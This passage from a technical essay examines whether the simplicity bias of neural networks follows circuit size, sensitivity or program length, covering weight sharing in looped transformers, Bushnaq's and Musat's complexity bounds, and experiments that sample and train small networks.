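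However, the gates counted have to be the network's own, which are neurons. The AND of all n bits takes n − 1 two-input gates, as parity does, but is far more common. A single neuron can compute this AND, while the usual construction for parity needs n hidden neurons. The first fires when at least one bit is 1, the second when at least two are, and so on. The same construction works for any function that depends only on the number of 1s, using one neuron for each point at which the output changes as that number increases. The output changes once for majority and n times for parity. For these functions, a preference for few neurons and a preference for low sensitivity look much the same.

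Other gates give a different ranking. One neuron with a cosine activation can compute parity by multiplying the number of 1s by π, because the cosine is then 1 for even counts and −1 for odd ones. This may partly explain why some of Teney's networks with wave-like activations and large signals could learn sums modulo 4.

The distribution of starting weights also matters. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024) prove in *Learning High-Degree Parities* that gradient descent can efficiently learn the parity of all the bits if every starting weight is +1 or −1 with equal probability, up to scale, but not if enough Gaussian noise is added to those weights. With weights of +1 and −1, each neuron's weighted sum of the bits is even exactly when the number of 1s is even, whatever the signs, so the sum determines the answer before training. Sums with Gaussian weights don't have this property.

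Reusing weights also changes the code. Hahn and Rofin note that recurrent networks, which apply the same weights to each bit in turn, fit parity easily and still compute it correctly on inputs longer than those in training.

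## Whether reusing weights turns circuit size into description length

Suppose a computation repeats one step 50 times, and carrying out the step requires fixing 1,000 weights at 4 bits each. If every layer has its own weights, the network needs 50 copies of the step, which take 200,000 bits of volume. If the network is looped, meaning it applies the same layers repeatedly, it needs only one copy, which takes 4,000 bits, plus whatever is needed to stop after the last pass. A counter that goes up to 50 needs only six binary digits, so stopping might take a few hundred more bits, or none if the architecture always makes exactly 50 passes.

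Suppose that a lookup rule fits the same training examples and takes 20,000 bits to specify. With separate layers, a random draw is 2^180,000 times as likely to produce the lookup rule as the repeated step, but with looped layers the repeated step is more likely by a factor of more than 2^15,000. Looping doesn't make the lookup rule more likely, and may make it slightly less likely because the later passes must preserve its answer. With separate layers, the repeated step would be more likely than the lookup rule only if it ran fewer than five times.

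The counting argument for narrow teachers inside wide students still works with loops, because active neurons that ignore idle ones in one pass ignore them in every pass. Suppose a looped network with 1,000 neurons per layer and 4-bit parameters applies the scrambling rule to 100 bits a million times. Each gate fixes about 1,001 parameters, so the roughly 100 gates of a single application fix about 400,000 bits. Including the weights that read in the input and pass values along, the total should stay below a million bits. By the same count, a network with separate layers needs 100 million gates and about 400 billion bits. The coding theorem allows a total as low as about 1,000 bits. Most of the bits still fixed in the looped network are used to make active neurons ignore idle ones.

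In a looped network, extra running time therefore barely reduces a function's volume, up to the number of passes the network can make. A function that cannot be computed within that limit has zero volume. So the fair comparison for a looped network's volumes is description length with a limit on running time, rather than K itself.

### Sharing across positions and across layers

A transformer layer reuses the same weights at every position in the sequence. A standard transformer has separate weights for each layer, but a looped transformer also reuses weights across layers. An example in *From Growing to Looping* (2026) runs a block of four layers six times, which gives 24 layers of computation from four layers of weights.

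In a standard transformer, repeating a step in parallel therefore takes fewer bits to describe than repeating it in series. Applying the 1,000-weight step at 50 positions in parallel takes 4,000 bits, while applying it 50 times in a row takes 200,000.

Reusing weights makes a large difference when copying a string. In a fully connected network, copying 100 bits takes at least 525 bits of volume, because copying in order is no more likely than copying in any other fixed order. This symmetry argument fails for a transformer, which uses the same weights at every position. A rule that copies the symbol at each position takes as many bits for 10 symbols as for 1,000. A transformer can in effect apply one instruction at every position, but it has no instruction for repeating a step.

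Writing out intermediate steps lets a language model apply the same weights repeatedly, so those weights can define different volumes depending on whether the model answers in a single pass or writes out steps first.

Trained looped networks behave roughly as the 50-step example predicts. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) summarises earlier work as finding that sharing layers reduces a network's capacity to memorise somewhat but makes it somewhat better at reasoning. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes a bias towards one reusable update rule rather than a separate computation for each layer. Neither finding isolates the effect of volume, because a looped network has fewer parameters than an ordinary one of the same depth and would memorise less for that reason alone.

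Sharing weights also doesn't force a network to repeat the same computation, though it lets the network do so without more parameters. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) trained looped transformers to start at one point of a graph and follow its arrows for eight steps. One model made eight passes through a two-layer block and another made six, so the second couldn't take exactly one step per pass. The models' predictions after each pass showed that a single model could use different algorithms in different passes. This is possible because the values a network carries from pass to pass can affect what the shared weights do next.

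### A universal machine inside a transformer

The 50-step example concerns one repeated step, but the description-length view needs every short program to have a large volume. In the discussion under *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, by Lucius Bushnaq, Kaarel and Dmitry, a commenter doubts that anyone will find a link between networks and programs as precise as the link to circuits, because a small program can run for a long time and so may have no small circuit. That objection is strong for a network with separate layers. Bushnaq tried to get around it with a network that feeds its output back into its input.

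*Proof idea* and its comments outline a construction by Bushnaq that divides a transformer's layers into two groups. A few layers simulate a universal machine, which can run any program within limits on time and memory. The others store the program's code and supply it to the machine. Each pass through the transformer advances the simulation, so a longer run needs more passes but no more weights. A shorter program leaves more of the storage weights unused, and these can vary. A uniform draw of the parameters therefore favours short programs, just as a uniform draw of fixed-length programs does when the bits after the end of a program are free.

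The bound includes 4.5 + 2.5d parameters for each bit of the program, where d is the number of values the transformer carries at each position. With d = 1,000 and 8-bit parameters, this is about 20,000 bits of volume per bit of program, or 20 million for a 1,000-bit program. The machine itself adds a fixed amount. Bushnaq calls the storage scheme "stupidly inefficient" and thinks a better one could bring the factor down to 1, but has no proof.

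Even so, the bound guarantees a minimum volume for every function with a short program that runs within the limits, which the coding theorem does not. The coding theorem puts a function's negative log volume, in bits, at no less than about K, and Bushnaq's construction puts it at no more than a large multiple of K, ignoring fixed terms in both cases. This range is wide enough that circuit size still matters. In a network with 1,000 neurons per layer and 8-bit parameters, each gate adds about 8,000 bits, so wiring up a circuit directly guarantees a larger volume than simulating a 1,000-bit program if the circuit has fewer than about 2,500 gates.

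### Two conjectures and the problem of idle weights

A few months later, in *From SLT to AIT*, Bushnaq expressed the requirements for a tight link as two conjectures about prediction error. They compare a learner that averages over programs with one that averages over a network's parameter settings.

1. The program learner predicts nearly as well as any single parameter setting. Its extra error is at most the volume cost of that setting plus the length of a description of the architecture.
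2. The network learner predicts nearly as well as any single program that runs within the time and memory limits. Its extra error is at most the length of that program plus the cost of building the universal machine inside the network.

If both are true, replacing programs with a network matters little more than switching programming languages. Bushnaq expects something like the first to hold, because a program can simulate a network to any chosen precision. The second is probably false for architectures in general, because the post's definition of an architecture includes families of polynomials, which can't simulate a universal machine.

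Bushnaq originally thought that the second conjecture would hold for any architecture that can simulate such a machine, but couldn't prove it for transformers that write out intermediate steps, because the parameters of unused storage can't vary freely enough. Suppose that a storage neuron has 100 parameters of 8 bits each, 800 bits in all, and holds one bit of the program. For the complexity measured by volume to equal the program's length, the other 799 bits must be able to take any value without affecting the computation. If the program is too short to need the neuron, all 800 bits must be free to vary.

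The large negative biases in Bushnaq's scheme switch idle neurons off, but they can't vary freely, and they limit how large the other weights can be. A neuron in use fixes far more than one bit. In the comments, Bushnaq explains that a scheme may store very little code per parameter, as long as the leftover bits are completely free. A scheme would also work if every bit of every storage weight held a bit of the program, though Bushnaq thinks that would be even harder. It is unknown whether a cleverer storage scheme exists or whether the architecture needs a further property.

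The factor of 20,000 matters because it multiplies the number of bits a learner may have to get wrong. Unlike a constant added to K, it does not become negligible for complicated functions. Two programs of 1,000 and 1,010 bits differ in probability by a factor of about 1,000 under a universal prior, while the guarantees for the same programs in the transformer differ by a factor of about 2^200,000.

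### Murfet's reply

Daniel Murfet questioned the link itself in the comments on *Proof idea*. In Solomonoff induction, K appears because the method's designer chooses to weight a program of K bits by 2^(−K). Any other positive weights also give an error bound, so treating networks as programs doesn't by itself bring in K. Murfet added that with continuous parameters, the choice of prior contributes only a constant to the error, while the learning coefficient λ multiplies the logarithm of the number of examples. K can therefore matter in that setting only through λ.

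Bushnaq answered that no one has to choose the weights by hand, because the unused storage in the network produces them. Murfet agreed, but said this gives only an upper bound on λ, "something like λ≤K", because the network may have other ways to compute the function that leave more parameters free. Murfet, Clift and Wallbridge had proved a similar inequality in 2021 for a continuous space of noisy Turing machine codes, where unused parts of a code also have no effect.

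Bushnaq compared this to translating between two programming languages. A programmer can always write an interpreter for the first language in the second, but the shortest program in the second language usually won't contain one. Precision also matters because a parameter with unlimited precision can store any number of bits, so λ could be well below the number of bits in the program.

The inequality helps the description-length view because it puts a lower limit on volume. But it doesn't show that volume tracks K among functions that networks can compute more directly. Two functions with equally short programs might have very different volumes if one suits the network's own operations.

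### The smallest norm in a looped transformer

*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) gives an exact answer to the corresponding question for the weight norm. It studies looped transformers whose weights are multiples of a fixed step δ, up to a fixed maximum size, so a single weight can't store unlimited information. The transformer applies one block repeatedly and adds a blank position to its sequence after each pass, so it never runs out of memory. One neuron controls when it outputs a symbol, and another controls when it halts.

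To measure the norm, raise the size of each weight to a power p, add up the results and divide by δ^p. With p = 2 this is the sum of squares that ordinary weight decay penalises. The smallest nonzero weight then counts as 1. Call the total N. Musat proves that for the network with the smallest N that computes f,

N ≈ K(f) / log₂ K(f),

where the ratio of the two sides goes to 1 as K(f) goes to infinity. Running time doesn't appear in the formula. A function with a short program has a small norm even if the program takes 10^100 steps.

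One half of the proof, which doesn't need loops, turns a network into a program. It first deletes every neuron whose incoming weights are all zero. Each nonzero weight adds at least 1 to N, so at most N nonzero weights and about N neurons remain. The program records the position of each nonzero weight, which takes about log₂ N bits, and its value. The values together take a number of bits proportional to N. A fixed piece of code runs the network from this list. So K(f) is at most N log₂ N plus a multiple of N, and N can't be much smaller than K(f)/log₂ K(f).

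The other half turns a program into a network, and here the loop is essential:

1. Store the program in a square matrix whose entries are all 0 or δ. The value of an entry holds at most one bit, but in a large matrix that is mostly zeros, the position of each δ holds many more. The pattern of positions encodes the program.
2. Read the matrix one entry at a time. One group of neurons points to a row and another to a column. On every pass the column pointer moves along by one, and when it reaches the end the row pointer moves down. If the pointers are at row i and column j, the neuron for row i receives the entry plus δ minus δ, which is just the entry. Every other row's neuron receives its own entry minus δ, which is never positive, so ReLU sets it to 0.
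3. Write each entry into the blank position that the transformer adds on that pass, so that the sequence becomes the tape of a Turing machine.
4. Run a fixed universal machine on the tape. Each position is one cell, attention fetches the contents of neighbouring cells, and the rest of the block applies the machine's rules.

Only the first step needs many weights. If the matrix has b rows, the pointers take about 11b nonzero weights, which becomes negligible next to the matrix as the program gets longer. The universal machine takes a fixed number of weights. With separate layers, the network would need a new copy of the pointers and the machine for every pass.

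The limit is far beyond the length of any real program. For a program of a million bits, the formula gives N as about 50,000. Musat's recipe uses a matrix with 2,518 rows and about 375,000 nonzero entries, although an exact count of the patterns shows that 146,000 would be enough. The recipe comes within 10% of the formula only for programs of more than 2^370 bits. The theorem is therefore better evidence about which measure the norm follows than about the size of the norm in any real network.

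Musat's result is still much tighter than Jacot's for residual networks, where converting a circuit to a network and back can square the circuit's size. The two halves of Musat's proof have the same leading constant.

Musat also shows that, in the limit of very complex tasks, training with weight decay would compress data about as well as the best program if it found the best possible network. The penalty would have to grow with the logarithm of the length of the task's shortest total description. Nobody knows that length in advance, but a rough estimate is enough. The theorem covers only the best network and doesn't show that gradient descent finds it.

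### Small norm and large volume

It would be natural to infer that looped networks with random weights favour short programs. Musat tested this idea and got a partial negative result. Suppose that all the weights come independently from one distribution, and let the network grow. The outcome depends on the expected number of nonzero weights:

- If that number grows without limit, the probability that the norm stays below any fixed value goes to zero.
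- If it settles at a finite value, the probability that the network ever outputs anything goes to zero.

In the second case, the few nonzero weights almost never connect. To output a symbol, a network needs a nonzero weight leading into some neuron and another leading from that neuron to the output. Suppose a network carries 1,000 values from pass to pass, has 1,000 hidden neurons and no attention, and has 100 nonzero weights on average. These weights have about two million possible positions, and the chance of such a connection is at most about 1 in 400. In a network ten times as wide with the same average number of nonzero weights, the chance is at most about 1 in 40,000.

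Ordinary random weights belong to the first case, because almost all of them are nonzero. For them, the result implies only that small-norm networks are rare. It doesn't determine which functions the large-norm networks compute, and those networks may account for nearly all the volume of a simple function. Volume includes every setting that computes the function, whereas the smallest norm depends on only one of them. In the one-neuron network with 36 settings, for example, eight pairs of weights give the constant 1 when b = 1.5, and only one of those pairs is all zeros.

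Musat's own construction shows how much the norm and the volume can differ as measures of complexity. The part of the network that stores and reads a million-bit program has about 76 million weights, of which at most about 403,000 are nonzero. The zeros add nothing to the norm. But if they all had to be zero, the probability of drawing them at random, with 16 possible values per weight, would be about 2^(−300,000,000). Many of the zeros could probably change without affecting what the network computes, and other settings may compute the same function, so the true volume could be far larger, but the norm theorem can't be used to determine whether it is.

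The norm is also hard to read as a probability, because no prior can make a function's probability fall by a constant factor for each extra unit of N. Roughly 2^K functions have descriptions of K bits, and their smallest norms are only about K/log₂ K. Whatever the constant factor, the number of functions grows faster than their probabilities shrink, so the probabilities would sum to infinity.

Musat leaves open whether ordinary random weights, with no limit on the expected norm, produce a sensible distribution over programs, and what happens if the size of the network is random too. Ebtekar and colleagues call for measuring how close successful architectures come to a universal bias before training.

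*Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) gives a positive result for a different kind of random computation. It passes random bits repeatedly through recurrent networks with random weights and studies the output strings. With a suitable choice of networks, the distribution of these strings approaches the universal distribution of the coding theorem as the number of rounds and the permitted string length grow. The networks can stay below a fixed size because the random input can act as a program. So random weights don't in themselves prevent a universal bias, but parameter volume is a harder case because the input is given and the weights alone must supply the program.

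### Priors that reward short programs by design

Shaw and colleagues choose their own distribution over weights, which avoids the question of what random weights favour. Their compiler turns a program into the weights of a transformer. The program is stored in extra symbols in front of the input, and the rest of the network acts as an interpreter. They can then give the weights for a program of z bits a probability of 2^(−z), and every other setting a probability of zero.

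That distribution is of little use for training, so they also construct a smoother one from mixtures of Gaussians. It reaches the same description length, up to a constant, under two conditions. The layers must share their weights, so that a longer running time adds no parameters. Groups of weights must also share a prior, so that more memory doesn't make the prior longer to describe. Weights for the unused part of the program tape simply follow the prior and add nothing to the description length, a freedom Bushnaq's idle neurons lack.

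Shaw and colleagues also calculate what happens with more standard weight encodings. In the table, S is the memory limit, T is the time limit, and each row removes one more feature.

| Encoding | Limit on the bits needed for a program of z bits |
|---|---|
| Coarsely rounded weights, adjustable program space, shared layers | z + log₂ S |
| Without the rounding | a multiple of z, plus log₂ S |
| Also without adjustable program space | proportional to S |
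| Also without shared layers | proportional to S, plus a term proportional to T |

The last row generalizes the 50-step example. Without shared layers, every step of running time makes the encoding longer, even if the steps are identical.

Where the program is stored also matters. Shaw and colleagues considered storing it in the network's main weight matrices by making the layers wider. The width then grows in proportion to the program's length, so the number of weights grows with the square of that length, and a 1,000-bit program takes on the order of a million bits to store. Musat's matrix also grows nearly with the square of the program's length, but its zeros add nothing to the norm.

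A suitable prior doesn't guarantee that training will find the short program. Shaw and colleagues trained transformers on parity and tested them on inputs longer than those in training. A version that started from compiled weights needed about 870 bits to describe and got every test input right. Training from random weights with the same objective produced a network that needed about 2.8 million bits. It fit the training data perfectly but got only 60% of the longer inputs right, compared with 56% for ordinary training. In a simpler test, they traced a similar failure partly to the prior, which collapsed to a single peak during training, whereas the compact solution needs several narrow ones. The failure is stronger evidence about the optimiser than about which functions have short descriptions.

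Even when a network's layers are separate, an encoding can give the network a shorter description if the layers repeat. Chatterjee and Sudijono (2026), in *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data*, translate programs in a small language with loops into ordinary feedforward networks. Each loop becomes a long run of identical blocks of layers. Their encoding has a symbol for "repeat this k times", so the description contains the block only once, plus k in binary.

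One of their programs checks whether a number between 1 and N is prime, using nested loops. For N = 1,000, the network built from it contains more than a trillion copies of the innermost block, but its description length grows only with the logarithm of N. They prove that, among networks that fit n random examples, the one with the shortest description misclassifies a new number with probability at most proportional to (ln N)/n.

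So this code does count repeated weights only once, because it has a "repeat" symbol. A random draw of separate layers has no equivalent. For the step that runs 50 times, the code would need one block of weights and a few extra symbols, but the chance of drawing all 50 copies at random would still be about 2^(−200,000).

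## What sampling and training experiments can tell apart

Sampling random networks and counting how often each function appears gives the most direct evidence about which functions have a large volume. This works for small networks and common functions, but a probability like 2^(−200,000) is too small to check this way.

### Random draws on seven bits

Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled 10^8 random parameter settings of their 7-input network to see how volume relates to complexity, and scored the resulting functions on four measures. The first was Lempel-Ziv complexity, and the second was the number of operations in the function when written as a minimised OR of ANDs. The other two measured sensitivity to changes in the input. The third was the share of single-bit flips that change the output plus the share of two-bit flips that do. The fourth was the share of inputs for which at least one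 single-bit flip changes the output.

Probability fell as any of the four scores rose, and the common functions had low scores on all of them. None of the four is circuit size in the usual sense, since the smallest OR of ANDs can be far larger than the smallest circuit, as it is for parity. The combined sensitivity score is about the same for parity as for a random truth table. Flipping one input bit always changes parity and flipping two never does, so parity scores 1 + 0, while a random truth table scores about 1/2 + 1/2.

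Lempel-Ziv complexity seems to miss part of these networks' bias. The group also trained the network on target functions obtained from random parameters. Some of these had the highest possible Lempel-Ziv complexity, but the network still predicted their missing values better than guessing. On truly random truth tables, it did no better than guessing, or worse. So those targets have some regularity that helps the network predict missing values and that Lempel-Ziv complexity doesn't measure, which could be a short program, a small circuit or low sensitivity.

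Lopsidedness doesn't fully explain the variation in error either. An experiment on a slightly smaller network, with two hidden layers of 20 neurons, used only targets that output 1 on exactly half of the inputs. Errors still varied a lot across these targets, and rose with both Lempel-Ziv complexity and the combined sensitivity score.

Going from no hidden layers to two also made complex functions more common, probably because the network could compute more functions. With five or eight hidden layers, the distribution shifted back towards low Lempel-Ziv complexity. This shift is expected if each ReLU layer makes different inputs look more alike, but a preference for short programs could also produce it.

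### Changing the strength of the bias

Sampling one kind of network can't show that its bias towards simple functions makes it generalise, because some other property of the network might be responsible. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) therefore varied the bias while keeping the architecture the same. They used networks with 7 inputs, 10 layers of 40 neurons and tanh activations. A wider spread of starting weights weakens the bias in these networks but has hardly any effect in ReLU networks.

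Researchers drew 10^8 random parameter settings and varied the standard deviation of the weights from 1 to 8. At a standard deviation of 1, a random network was about equally likely to produce a function of any Lempel-Ziv complexity. This requires a strong bias toward simple functions, because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity, so the probability of each individual function has to roughly halve.

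The group estimated that, at 8, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but nearly all draws gave complex functions because there are so many more of them. A slightly weaker bias toward simplicity is enough to cause this. If probability fell by a factor of only 2^0.8 per bit of complexity, functions with 100 bits would together be about a million times as common as those with near zero.

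Mingard and colleagues then trained the networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. On simple targets, the networks with the wide spread made many more errors. They usually settled on a function more complex than the target, while the networks with the narrow spread usually settled on a simpler one. Both did badly on very complex targets. A wider spread and more layers also led to more errors in larger tanh networks trained on images of digits or everyday objects.

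### Why these data can't choose between the measures

These experiments show that random networks have a strong bias and that weakening it hurts generalisation on simple targets. They are much less useful for working out what kind of simplicity the bias favours.

Part of the problem is that functions of 7 bits are too small for any of them to have a short program but need an enormous circuit or a very long computation. Each has a circuit with fewer than 100 two-input gates, and nine layers of such gates are always enough, though the nine-layer circuit may need more gates. Long computations also can't be told apart from short ones. There are only 128 strings of 7 bits, so a rule that turns one into another starts repeating within 128 steps, and a small table can replace it however many times it runs.

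The draws also reveal only the most common functions. A function that occupies much less than 2^-33 of the parameter volume is unlikely to appear even once in 10^10 draws, and at most 2^33 of the 2^128 functions can occupy more than that. The common ones include constants and functions with a few exceptional outputs, which are simple by any measure. The functions on which the measures disagree are probably much rarer. In the network whose parameter volume tracks formula length, for example, seeing 7-bit parity once would take around 10^125 draws.

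The tanh experiment is also ambiguous because the spread of the weights determines whether the layers pull similar inputs together or push them apart, so changing it directly changes how sensitive the functions are. Lempel-Ziv complexity may rise only because sensitive functions usually have irregular truth tables. For the image networks, the group measured complexity by how many images lie close to a point where the label changes, which is itself a kind of sensitivity.

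### A test with matched functions

A better test would compare functions that agree on one measure and differ widely on another. It would need more than 7 input bits so that the measures can diverge enough. With 12 bits, a truth table has 4,096 entries, few enough to check them all. A random table takes about 340 gates, so functions with 100 or 200 gates are still well below the maximum.

One could build a function that applies a reversible rule several times to a 12-bit string and outputs the first bit of the result. Each application gives another 12-bit string and takes about 12 gates. Because the rule is reversible, different inputs always lead to different final strings, so the function outputs 1 on exactly half of its inputs. If the rule mixes the bits well, eight applications give a function with about 96 gates and a sensitivity near 1/2.

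A second function applies the same rule eight times but reorders the bits differently after each application. It needs the same number of gates, but a program for it is about 200 bits longer because it has to list the seven additional orders, at about 29 bits each. The table shows this pair and two others.

| Pair of 12-bit functions | Similar in | Different in | Gap in volume cost with separate layers | Gap with looped layers |
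|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of six of the bits, and a random table | sensitivity, number of 1s | program length, circuit size | none if only sensitivity matters, otherwise large | the same |
| One step repeated 8 times, and 8 steps with different wiring | circuit size, depth, sensitivity | program length, by about 200 bits | none if volume follows circuit size, about 200 bits if it follows program length | large, because only the repeated step can reuse its weights |
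| One step repeated 8 times, and the same step 16 times | program length, sensitivity | circuit size (about 96 and 192 gates), depth | none if volume follows program length, at least 96 bits if it follows circuit size | small |

Symmetry partly answers how the volume for a repeated step compares with the volume for differently wired steps. Suppose a fully connected network has separate layers, with weights drawn independently from one distribution, and each block of layers carries out one step. Rewiring the connections between two steps only reorders some weights, which doesn't change their probability. The settings that carry out the steps one block at a time therefore have the same volume for both functions, and any gap would have to come from settings that compute the functions in some other way. If the function with the repeated step still turned out to be 2^200 times as likely, that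 would be strong evidence that volume tracks description length.

In the comparison of 8 and 16 repetitions, each looped network should make as many passes as its function has steps, because otherwise the shorter function would need extra parameters to stop early. To isolate depth, one could build random circuits with 96 gates in either four wide layers or 16 narrow ones, then keep pairs that have the same sensitivity and output 1 on the same number of inputs. The gate counts would only be upper limits on the size of each function's smallest circuit, because it's hard to prove that a 12-bit function has no smaller one.

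Drawing networks at random wouldn't work here, since the volume costs are probably hundreds or thousands of bits. Physicists have a method for estimating such small volumes, called the Wang-Landau algorithm. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, applied it to networks whose weights are all 1 or −1. It takes a random walk through the settings and keeps a running estimate of how much volume there is at each level of accuracy:

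1. Flip a few weights and work out the new accuracy.
2. If the estimated volume at the new accuracy is smaller than at the old one, accept the change. If it is larger, accept with a probability equal to the old estimate divided by the new one.
3. Raise the estimate for the accuracy where the walk now is, which makes it less likely to return.
4. When the walk has visited all accuracies about equally often, start again with smaller increases.

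A walk spends equal time at each accuracy if it weights each one by the inverse of its volume. If the weights come from estimated volumes, even visits therefore show that the estimates are roughly proportional to the true volumes.

The method is slow. The longest run by Pakman and colleagues took 645 hours for 600 training examples and covered only settings with at most five training errors. Measuring P(f) for a 12-bit function would mean covering the full range from about half of the 4,096 outputs correct to all of them. Scrambled functions make this harder, because a network that gets slightly more outputs right may be no closer to computing the function. The walk could start from a network built by hand, but it might never reach other ways of computing the function, which would make the estimated volume too small.

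### Guess and check against gradient descent

Knowing what volume tracks would help to predict the results of training only if training tends to produce functions with a large volume, as it seems to for 7-bit functions. Valle Pérez and colleagues trained their network many times on 118 of the 128 inputs and recorded how often it produced each function. These frequencies agreed well, with some scatter, with the probabilities from a Gaussian process, which describes the behaviour of infinitely wide random networks.

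That test was fairly easy, because only 10 outputs were left open, which allowed just 1,024 possible functions. The agreement was also much worse when the Gaussian process was based on smaller weights. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the parameters using a few examples at a time, couldn't get this network to fit the training data, so the group used two variants.

Mingard and colleagues used the random draws to predict the complexity of trained networks. For each level of complexity, they multiplied the share of random networks at that level by the chance that the most accurate functions at that level would fit all the training examples. The predictions matched the main trends with both strong and weak bias and for several training set sizes.

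For images, the evidence is more mixed. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) showed in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* that settings can fit the training data and still generalise badly. They trained small networks to get 11 training examples right and five test examples wrong, which ordinary training doesn't do. To test whether SGD is what avoids such settings, they compared it with methods that use no gradients, including guess and check, the random drawing that Buzaglo and colleagues analysed. With few training examples, these methods reached test accuracy comparable to that of SGD, which suggested that good settings are more common than bad ones.

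Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that the starting weights used by Chiang's group had put SGD at a disadvantage. The group drew every weight uniformly between −1 and 1. Weights that large make a network's outputs very large, so once it fits the training examples, its loss is almost zero and SGD has little left to improve. In practice, people start with smaller weights, scaled to the size of each layer. The scale doesn't affect guess and check, because multiplying a layer of these ReLU networks by a positive number doesn't change which label gets the higher score.

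With 16 images of the handwritten digits 0 and 7, SGD from the large starting weights averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images, compared with 82.8% for guess and check. With properly scaled weights, SGD reached 96.3%. Peleg and Hein also ran SGD on networks found by guess and check, which already fit the training images, and it nearly always improved them. They conclude that the functions SGD finds take up only a small part of the volume that fits the data.

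Widening the networks helped SGD but did little for guess and check, and it didn't change how likely a random network was to fit the training data. Chiang's group had reported that random networks improve with width, based on comparing networks with a similar loss after dividing their outputs by a measure of weight size. When Peleg and Hein instead divided by how steeply the outputs change with the input, the trend reversed, so this part of the dispute depends heavily on the choice of measure.

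More layers made guess and check worse, and made SGD worse or left it unchanged. Deeper random networks were also less likely to fit the training data, which Peleg and Hein take as a sign that they compute more complex functions. Another possible reason for the poorer fit is that deep random ReLU networks tend towards constant functions, which can't fit a training set that contains both digits.

Theory doesn't settle how width and depth matter in general. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* studies matrix factorisation, a simplified model that multiplies its parameter matrices together. The paper proves that guess and check gets worse with width and better with depth in this model. Both results differ from Peleg and Hein's.

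### Larger training sets

Guess and check is only practical for very small training sets. A random function fits 16 images with two possible labels about once in 65,536 tries, and 32 images about once in four billion. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training images.

Wang-Landau methods can handle more data. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, used one on a small network that classified points on a spiral. Among the parameter settings that fit the training data, those with the most volume had very high test accuracy, which rose with depth. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, extended the approach to networks with up to a million parameters, where "entropy" means the logarithm of the volume. At a low training loss, the highest-entropy networks generally did better on new data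 than networks trained with SGD. Yang and colleagues found a larger advantage in narrow networks, and according to Pakman and colleagues, it disappeared in one of their examples when the network was wide enough.

Random networks did much worse than SGD-trained networks in one set of experiments and somewhat better in another. Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of training data explained the difference, so they tested training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images with ten possible labels. The table shows the accuracy of their base network, which has 75,958 weights, on new images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothes (Fashion-MNIST). For random networks, which fit every training image, it shows the test accuracy at which the volume is largest. The last column is the random networks' error rate divided by that of gradient descent.

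| Dataset and training images | Random networks | Gradient descent | Gap in points | Ratio of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| MNIST, 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| MNIST, 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 | 1.4 |

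The gap in percentage points shrinks as the training set grows, and Pakman and colleagues think this probably resolves the conflict. There are many different ways to fit a small training set, and gradient descent finds unusually good ones. With more data, the volume concentrates in a narrower range of test accuracies, closer to what gradient descent achieves.

The shrinking gap is weaker evidence than it appears, because both methods make fewer errors with more data, which leaves less room for them to differ. On MNIST, the ratio of the random networks' errors to gradient descent's rose from 1.7 to 2.2 as the data increased, and it also rose in the deeper and wider networks. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell in all three networks.

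Most of the narrowing also happened between 30 and 300 images. From 300 to 600 images, the gap to gradient descent on the full training set grew in only one of the six cases, the deeper network on MNIST, where it went from 8.3 to 12.6 points. The gap to SGD grew in three of the six. These figures give no evidence that random networks would overtake gradient descent with more data, although they did in the experiments of Yang and colleagues. Those experiments also used a different sampling method and different networks, so the amount of data may not be the only reason the results differ.

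Gradient descent can also end up with less typical settings that generalise worse. In "grokking", a network fits its training data early but does well on new data only much later. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* compares the early stage to a liquid that cools too quickly and turns into glass. On this account, gradient descent gets stuck in a small volume of settings that fit the training data, then gradually moves to the larger volume where networks generalise.

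Equal accuracy in random and trained networks wouldn't show which kind of simplicity volume tracks. Pakman and colleagues point out that how well a parameter setting generalises depends on the data as well as the setting. Settings that generalise well can have a large volume only if the network's bias suits the task, and biases towards short programs, small circuits and low sensitivity would probably each suit digit recognition.

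### Trained networks as compressors

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, tested more directly how trained networks choose between a simple rule and an accurate one. They compared networks with an ideal compressor that transmits a dataset's labels in two parts: a description of a rule, then the corrections to the rule's predictions. The best rule is the one that minimizes the combined length of the two parts.

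Suppose a simple rule takes 100 bits to describe and another 0.5 bits per label to correct its errors, while a more complex rule takes 1,000 bits to describe and 0.1 bits per label to correct. For 1,000 labels, the simple rule needs 600 bits in total and the complex one needs 1,100. The totals are equal at 2,250 labels, and beyond that the complex rule needs fewer bits.

In the experiment, networks had to classify handwritten digits as small or large. Colour was an easier but less reliable clue than the digit's shape, and some versions added a watermark that was more reliable than shape but required memorising many patterns. As the number of training images grew, the networks switched from colour to shape, or from shape to the watermark. The training-set sizes at which they switched correlated at 0.976 with the sizes the compressor predicted. Adding more watermark patterns delayed the switch,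 as expected if a longer rule needs more data before its greater accuracy outweighs its extra length.

In this comparison, Marty and colleagues measured the length of a rule by training the same kind of network on data in which only one clue was useful. They had it predict each new label from the ones before, and added up the extra bits needed to correct its errors until it had learned the rule. A rule counts as short if the network learns it quickly, so this length isn't the length of the shortest program for the rule. The result shows that the speed at which a network learns each clue separately predicts which one it will use when more than one is useful, but not that the network is biased toward short programs in general.

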